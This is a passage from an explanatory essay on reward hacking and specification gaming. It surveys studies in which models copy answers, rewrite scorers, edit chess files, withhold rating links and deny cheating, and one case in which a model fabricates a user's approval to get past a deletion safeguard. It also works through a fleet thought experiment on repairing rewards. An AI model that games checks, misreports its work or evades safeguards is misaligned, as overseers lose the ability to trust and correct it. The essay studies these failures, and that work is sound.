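More capable models have exploited tests that nobody designed as traps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave recent models tasks in software development and AI research. Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer. The program searched the scorer's running code for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure its running time, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

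In the fleet example, these exploits are closer to typing in a speed of 500 knots than to sinking a ship, because o3 interfered with the measurement. METR counts both kinds of exploit as reward hacking.

On a broad set of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one of these research tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the difference arose partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks. The true rates may be higher, because when METR tried its two detection methods on runs from another model, each missed cases that the other found.

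o3 received no reward during these tests, so it couldn't have learned anything from its scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat earlier, in training, and that the behavior carried over to similar tasks. By contrast, researchers watched the merging agents as they trained on a particular flawed reward.

Models can hack much more often when a task is impossible. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they had no chance of beating. o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess game and one of METR's tasks to compare five models, and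 also found that o3 hacked most. In that comparison, Claude Opus 4 hacked less than its predecessor, Claude 3.7, so newer models don't always hack more.

Agents can also game tasks other than code and chess. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service agent must give every customer a link for rating its work, but it can raise its rating by leaving the link out when a customer is angry. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, an email assistant reads a message suggesting that the user replace the assistant, and the test is whether it advises the user to ignore the message.

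The customer-service setting is much like the fleet example. The agent raises its average by removing the lowest scores before anyone records them, and the remaining ratings are all genuine.

Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least often. The researchers acknowledge some instructions may have been ambiguous. But in most settings at least one model rarely used the exploit, which suggests the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow.

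### Measurements from late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside its task, and earned reward for it, in about 0.06 percent of training episodes on a large group of coding environments. The rate for the earlier Claude models in the comparison was between 0.12 and 0.44 percent.

Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, a monitoring model flagged attempts in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. The rate of rewarded cheating was therefore low mainly because attempts seldom earned a reward. The measure also covers only one kind of exploit, obtaining hidden answers, so it wouldn't count an agent that stepped back and forth over an arrow or sank a slow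 ship.

Mythos 5.1 did worse on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. In new tests, its behaviour resembled reward hacking about 15 percent of the time. For example, it searched for files that contained answers. When Anthropic audited its training environments for these tasks, it found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. The company had tested the environments beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the exploits. Tests with Pan and colleagues' smaller agents would have been misleading in the same way.

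Outside tests have found much higher rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes, the average pass rate was 26.1 percent. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs from the same benchmark. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Kouremetis's is a share of successful runs, NIST's is a share of all logs, and Anthropic's is a share of training episodes in which cheating earned reward.

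The newest models appear to cheat less, but the improvement may be smaller than test results suggest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on a set of planted temptations, against about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On closer inspection, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had sometimes misdescribed its own solutions and had exploited an unplanted flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. After a few days' work, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

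A low rate may also reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's examination of the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has published little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

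### From harmless exploits to harmful ones

An agent that learns to sink E has learned a bad habit, and it may also have learned more generally that only the score matters. If so, it might hide the loss from the staff or ignore an order to stop.

In some experiments, gaming learned on one set of tasks has spread to others. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained language models on examples of harmless gaming in short tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models went on to game new tasks, and one of them, GPT-4.1, sometimes also gave harmful responses unrelated to gaming. However, the models learned the exploits by imitating written examples, not by trial and error.

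In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers told a language model about possible exploits through extra documents or prompts, then trained it on programming tasks that the company had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat on the tests. It also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

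This shows that exploits learned in realistic training can lead to much worse behaviour, but not that they usually do. The researchers told the model about the exploits, chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, and let the cheating continue. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider bad behaviour did not appear.

One case arose by accident during the training of Mythos 5.1. Some of its computer tasks began at a login screen, but the instructions didn't include a password. Guessing common passwords sometimes worked and earned reward. Anthropic then built a test from environments that hadn't rewarded guessing. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details in every run and attempted something more serious in about 20 percent of them.

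Anthropic concludes that the habit spread from the faulty environments, which is plausible. But every other released Claude model in the test also guessed in every run, so the comparison can't show how much Mythos 5.1's own training contributed. The habit spread only to similar tasks. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1, the same model with extra safeguards, and found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception.

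Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and their findings fall between these results. The training, which included mathematics and coding, raised the rate of gaming by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the effect therefore reached office work that didn't resemble a programming test. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned exploits in training or had become better at reasoning about how someone would score them.

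### Whether knowing better is enough

A common objection to the fleet example is that it describes an outdated kind of agent. The boat-racing agent didn't know what a race was, and an agent could learn to sink its slowest ships without any concept of a ship. A modern language model knows that navies want to keep their ships and can explain why, so, according to this objection, it would never sink one to raise an average.

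Models can know what a user wants and still not act on it, as o3 has shown. After o3 planned to copy the answer in the graphics-processor task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all ten attempts. On some other tasks, it reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted, so a lack of understanding explains some cases but not all.

METR also added instructions to one task, such as not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. The model may not have believed this, since METR describes the scenario as somewhat contrived. It may also have seen the tasks as a game in which unconventional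 solutions were welcome.

Other models have responded better to instructions not to cheat. In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, telling models not to use a specific exploit nearly eliminated it in the sales setting but helped much less in the coding ones. A naval staff could give such an instruction only if it had already thought of the exploit. In Kouremetis's tests, a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33 percent to 8.5 percent. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test.

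A test by peralice gives stronger evidence that models can know better and still cheat. peralice added one sentence to the start of a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. Its rate of cheating fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. The sentence contained no guidance on how to do the task or which solutions were acceptable, so the model must already have been able to work out which were acceptable. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 percent to 53. This was a quick test of one task, and the sentence may also have led Fable 5.2 to suspect a trap.

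The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. A denial doesn't prove that a model knew it had done wrong, but it means the staff couldn't rely on asking models whether they had cheated.

Specification gaming also occurs in real work. Anthropic describes a case in which a safeguard required a user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete something. The model evidently took this requirement into account, since it fabricated a quotation in which the user gave permission, so that it could go ahead with the deletion and free computing capacity. Anthropic found that the model got around restrictions like this in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses.

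That low rate and the nature of the exploits support the objection to some extent. The models in these experiments copied answers, invented sales and edited files. None had to kill a ship's crew to improve its score, and a model that cheats on a programming test might well refuse to kill people. The experiments therefore don't show that a current language model, told to bring a real fleet to port quickly, would sink the slowest ship.

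A simulator makes the exploit more likely. No one drowns when a simulated ship sinks, and a model that recognised the simulation might reasonably treat the voyage as a game, as Lenat did with the fleets that EURISKO designed. If the staff kept training it on average speed, they would reinforce every simulated sinking. Knowing what navies want might make the model reluctant at first, but it would receive the same reward as an agent that had never heard of a navy. The staff would then have to hope that the model could tell real ships from simulated ones and would not sink the real ones.

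## Repairs to the fleet's reward and where they fail

A naval staff that lost its slowest ship to this exploit would probably rewrite the reward first. The table applies five new rules to the earlier fleet, whose ships A to E sail at 30, 28, 24, 18 and 10 knots. Each ship travels 1,200 miles at its own speed.

| New rule | Score with all five ships | Score if E sinks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
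| Divide the speeds by the original five ships | 22 knots | 20 knots | The agent sinks E if the ships must stay together |
| Reward the last ship's arrival time, capped at 150 hours | 120 hours | 150 hours | On longer voyages, losing a slow ship costs nothing |
| Reward the last ship's arrival time, capped at 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | Losing any ship costs nothing |
| Subtract 4 knots from the mean for each lost ship | 22 knots | 21 knots | The agent sinks the slowest ship of a more uneven fleet |
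| Forbid sinking | 22 knots | Not possible | The agent leaves E in port |

### Changing the formula

Dividing the fleet's total speed by the original five ships means that each sinking lowers the average by a fifth of the lost ship's speed, as long as the others don't speed up. In convoy they do, so sinking E still raises the average from 10 knots to 14.4. If D sinks too, the other three ships sail at 24 knots and the average stays at 14.4, so the agent isn't penalized for the second sinking. The agent can also still earn a high score by having the ships steam in circles.

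Rewarding early arrival stops the circling. The staff might score each voyage by the time at which the last ship arrives, but they would have to assign a time to any ship that sinks. If they cap every ship's time at 150 hours and give lost ships the cap, losing E worsens the score from 120 hours to 150, so the agent has a good reason to keep it afloat. With a cap of 100 hours, E counts as 100 whether it arrives late or sinks, and the agent could lose the whole fleet and still score 100. If the staff gave only lost ships a time of 100 hours and timed E normally, sinking E would improve the score by 20 hours.

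The 150-hour cap works only when every ship can arrive within 150 hours. On an 1,800-mile passage E needs 180 hours, so the agent again has no reason to keep E afloat. The cap also gives the agent no reason to protect the other ships after an accident, because the first loss fixes the score at 150. Averaging all five arrival times solves that problem, because the full fleet averages about 64 hours and each loss raises the average. But the agent could still bring E in sooner by throwing its ammunition and lifeboats overboard, since the staff times the ships but doesn't check what they carry.

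A penalty for each lost ship lets the staff keep mean speed as the reward. Sinking E raises the mean by 3 knots, and each later sinking raises it by less, so any penalty above 3 knots protects this fleet. But a penalty of 4 knots would fail in a fleet of four 30-knot ships and one 5-knot ship. Sinking the slow ship raises the mean from 25 knots to 30, so the agent still gains 1 knot after the penalty.

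The staff can work out a penalty that covers more fleets. In a fleet of n ships, one sinking raises the mean most when all the other ships sail at the top speed v. The gain is (v − x)/n, where x is the speed of the ship that sinks. If ships can sail at up to 30 knots, the gain can approach 15 knots in a fleet of two but can't exceed it, so a penalty of 15 knots is enough if ships sail separately. In convoy, sinking E raises the speed from 10 knots to 18, so even the original fleet needs a penalty above 8 knots.

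These figures assume that the staff subtracts the penalty every hour. A single deduction is much weaker, because the agent keeps collecting the higher average afterward. In the earlier decision problem, where sinking a ship took an hour and the voyage never ended, a single penalty would have to exceed 5 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 275 at 0.99. An enormous penalty could deter the sinking, but it might also teach the agent to stay in sheltered water and circle there, because every real voyage carries some risk of losing a ship.

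The staff could instead forbid sinking by removing any order to fire on a friendly ship. The agent then leaves E in port, and if the reward averages only the ships that make the voyage, the mean is again 25 knots. The staff can require every ship to leave port, but the agent could then send E home after an hour. The ban is still worth having, since leaving a ship in port is a much smaller loss than sinking it.

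### Constraints and side effects

Constrained reinforcement learning spares the staff from having to guess the size of the penalty. They specify a reward to maximise and, separately, a cost to keep below a limit:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected return, J_C(π) is its expected cost, and d is the limit. For the fleet, the cost is the number of ships lost per voyage. A common method turns the limit back into a penalty, λ, and adjusts it during training:

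maximise J_R(π) − λ × [J_C(π) − d]

new λ = old λ + η × [J_C(π) − d], but never less than 0

The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes. In an example where the return is the fleet's final mean speed, d is 0 and η is 0.4, the agent finds its best policy before each adjustment. Successive sinkings raise the mean by 3, 2.3, 1.7 and 1 knots. With λ at 0, the agent sinks four ships, and λ rises to 1.6. Three sinkings still raise the mean by more than λ, so the agent sinks three ships, and λ rises to 2.8. Now only sinking E adds more than λ, so the agent sinks only E, and λ rises to 3.2. The agent then sinks nothing.

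The method finds the right penalty for the fleets it trains on, but a penalty of 3.2 would not protect the 5-knot ship in the more uneven fleet unless the staff also trained on fleets like that one. The staff might set the limit d at 0.01, or one lost ship per hundred voyages, to allow for accidents. If there were no accidents, the agent would then earn the most reward by deliberately sinking E on about one voyage in a hundred. The limit also counts only lost ships, so leaving E in port does not count toward it.

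A side-effect penalty is meant to cover harms that nobody has listed. One version penalises the agent for changing what it could still achieve on a set of other tasks:

r′ = r − β × (1/N) × Σ |Vᵢ(now) − Vᵢ(if the agent had done nothing)|

In this formula r is the ordinary reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Vᵢ measures how well the agent could still do the i-th of N other tasks. Suppose there are five such tasks, each to bring a particular ship into some port, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent can still do the task and 0 if it can't. Sinking E changes one of the five values from 1 to 0, an average change of 0.2. Since the sinking gains 3 knots an hour, any β above 15 deters it. The formula doesn't depend on why the ship sank, so it penalizes deliberate exploits as well as true side effects.

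It can also penalise a rescue. If a storm would have sunk E at its moorings and the agent saved it by putting to sea, the outcome would again differ from doing nothing by one ship, so the penalty would be the same as for sinking one. The staff can avoid this by penalising only reductions in value. Leaving E in port still carries no penalty, because the agent could always fetch it later.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) has separate test environments for side effects and for reward gaming, including the boat race described earlier. It evaluates agents with scores that are hidden from them. A naval staff could do the same by counting safe arrivals and leaving that count out of the reward. Adding the count to the reward would give the agent a reason to protect the ships, but the staff would then need another way to check its work.

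### Learning the objective from people

All these repairs require the staff to write what they want as a formula. An agent could instead learn what they want from what they do. Rudner and Toner describe three ways to do this: copying demonstrations, inverse reward design, and learning from human feedback.

An agent that copied human captains would never sink E, because captains don't. But its skill would be limited to what captains can demonstrate, so this approach won't work where the staff wants the agent to find better routes than captains can.

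In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers want. The method assumes that they chose a reward that worked well under the conditions they had in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward, training conditions) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training conditions) × P(true reward)

Suppose that ships can't sink in the staff's simulator. Average speed would then be a reasonable reward whether or not the staff minds losing ships, so the agent can't tell from the reward whether it does. Say the agent assigns probability p to each lost ship being as bad as losing 50 knots of speed, and otherwise assumes that only speed matters. Sinking E then has an expected gain of 3 − 50p, so a p above 6 percent is enough to make the agent spare the ship. Rudner and Toner report that this kind of uncertainty makes systems more averse to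 risk and more inclined to seek correction.

The method depends on the list of possible true rewards, and it fails if none of them accounts for lost ships. It also fails if ships could sink in the simulator but the staff never thought about it. The agent would assume that they had considered the sinkings and still chosen average speed as the reward, and it would conclude that sinking E was acceptable.

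Learning from human feedback is far more common. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training the agent on it instead of on a formula. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people repeatedly watched two videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from hundreds of these judgments.

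The usual model of such choices is:

P(people prefer X to Y) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(X) − R(Y)))

If officers prefer five ships at 22 knots to four ships at 25 in 95 percent of comparisons, training makes the learned reward R about 2.9 higher for the full fleet. Nobody has to foresee the sinking, because the officers only have to recognise a bad voyage when they see one.

The officers can judge only what they see, though. If they watch the fleet on a tracking display, the agent could move E's beacon to D before sinking E. The display would show five ships making good speed, and the officers would prefer that voyage. The learned reward would then be higher for the deception, even though every officer had answered honestly.

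A learned reward is therefore another proxy, and two 2026 results described earlier apply to it. People who compare single steps can teach an agent to value speed for its own sake, and agents that withhold a rating link from angry customers corrupt the feedback before any model learns from it.

The problem has also affected a widely used product, GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users had sincerely liked the individual answers, so the ratings were accurate as a measure of that.

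### Putting the intention in writing

A staff that uses a language model can also explain in ordinary words what it wants, and AI companies now do this at length. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't address a situation. "Bring the fleet in quickly," for example, leaves out what to do about slow ships.

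In its new Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to minimise harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of their actions (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases its users didn't anticipate. OpenAI also wants a model to point out consequences that users may have overlooked and leave the decision to them, rather than decide privately what they "really" want. An agent following this guidance would ask the staff before sinking any of the fleet's ships.

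Under another rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. A model that followed this rule couldn't excuse a sinking by saying the ships were probably simulated. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects and thinks it should cover all effects. The fleet shows why, because the sinking, as explained earlier, is not a side effect.

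OpenAI also moved the Spec's general principle on controlling side effects from the highest level, which users can't override, to one they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A more general complaint is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

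Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on September 14, 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company means it to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, models must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A fleet agent following that rule would arrive late with E rather than sink it.

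There is little evidence yet about how much these documents change behaviour. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not used the document in training. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI tested how well its models followed an earlier version, using scenarios and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the early results showed improvement, but those results don't isolate the effect on specification gaming.

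A written statement can influence a model only if the model reads it or its developers train the model on it. In the experiments described earlier, telling models not to cheat nearly eliminated one exploit but hardly affected others, which suggests that having a model read a statement doesn't reliably change its behavior. Training can also work against the statement, as it would if the staff told a model to protect every ship but kept rewarding average speed.

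### Rewards from speed, energy and other measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that when people judge an agent's actions before seeing the results, the agent can't discover good strategies that those people underrate. Silver and Sutton would rather base rewards on measured consequences, such as speed and energy consumption, but both of these fail as rewards for the fleet.

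Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to combine many measurements, rather than speed alone, into one reward based on what the user wants. For someone who asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination then changes over time according to how satisfied the user is. They call this two-level optimisation, with human feedback as the goal at the top and the measured quantities below it.

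For the fleet, the combination might be:

reward = w₁ × mean speed + w₂ × ships afloat

Suppose that w₁ is 1 and w₂ starts at 0. The agent sinks E, the staff complains, and w₂ goes up. Once w₂ passes 3, sinking E no longer raises the agent's reward. The weight w₂ acts as a penalty for each lost ship, whose size the staff sets by complaining. As with a fixed penalty, a weight that protects this fleet may not protect the next one, although the staff can complain again. A simulated sinking harms no one, but at sea each complaint could follow the loss of a ship and its crew.

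Silver and Sutton think people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were told to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, its reward could change at the first signs of human concern, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise one another's targets after seeing someone game them, but acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

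Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of this kind of agent, agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn by reinforcement but thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) finds an exploit for each proposed measurement. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on people's feedback, a sufficiently powerful agent can force them to give good feedback.

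Byrnes expects some readers to object that the two-level scheme is more sophisticated than this. Byrnes also admits to being unsure of its details, which Silver and Sutton describe only briefly. As Byrnes reads it, the upper level chooses weights for perhaps a hundred measurements. If every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help.

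Much of the disagreement depends on that "if". The hackability theorem partly supports Byrnes, because it shows that almost any proxy will conflict with the true objective somewhere. But it sets no minimum on the harm, and Byrnes claims that every combination would be dangerous. A combination that gives enough weight to safe arrivals would probably be tolerable for a fleet agent that can only steer and fire. Byrnes is thinking of agents that could deceive or coerce the staff. The argument is much stronger for those agents, because they could also manipulate the staff's reports and complaints.

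The other disagreement is about timing. Trial and error works only if people notice the problem while they can still change the reward. Byrnes argues that an agent good enough at planning would expect them to intervene and would try to get around this like any other obstacle, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. A fleet agent might wait to sink E until the ship was out of radio contact. Shorter horizons would reduce the danger, as they did in the MONA experiments, but Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton want agents that can pursue goals over months or years. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a better plan, and thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found it.

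Silver had already conceded some of this in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, where he didn't claim to have the answers and thought that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton has also argued against regulating AI out of fear and in favour of "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. That argument is about who should control AI, and it does not answer Byrnes's technical objection.

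### Is this just a bug?

An engineer might find this concern excessive and say the fleet shows only that the staff wrote the first reward carelessly. On this view, the agent sank a ship in the simulator, somebody noticed, and somebody will fix the reward as programmers fix any other bug.

This is largely right for exploits that people can see. Rudner and Toner write that the simplest cases, such as a simulated robot that exploits a fault in the simulator, usually become obvious well before anyone uses the system in the real world. Byrnes also accepts that the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and changing the reward works well today and will for some time. Byrnes was too optimistic, however, in a comment under the 2025 post that called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor training problem that the big companies would soon correct without new ideas. The newest models do seem to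 cheat less.

Rudner and Toner also suggest asking, before using any system, what perverse behaviour its objective could encourage. If the objective is the fleet's average speed, simple arithmetic shows that sinking the slowest ships raises it. It is harder to foresee what an agent might do with a reward learned from thousands of human choices, because nobody can read the rule that reward contains.

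Some faults also take a long time to notice. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. Rudner and Toner report that engineers found after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". No one would have spotted this fault from a single rating, as they could spot a missing ship. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

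Repairs can make the remaining faults harder to see. Suppose the staff has banned firing on friendly ships and requires all five to make the whole voyage, but still rewards the mean speed of the ships afloat. A human captain would slow E down in a storm, but the agent keeps it at full speed because that keeps the mean higher. If E's hull fails and it sinks, the mean rises. The loss looks like an accident because none of the agent's orders looks like an attack.

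If this raises E's chance of sinking from 1 in 1,000 voyages to 1 in 100, the staff would have only about a 40 percent chance of seeing E sink in 50 test voyages, and they might blame a single loss on bad luck. They would need about 300 voyages for a 95 percent chance of seeing it sink. Training might include many thousands of voyages, enough for the agent to learn from a difference that the tests would probably miss. The staff could find the problem much sooner from records of E's speed in heavy seas, but only if someone thought to check them.
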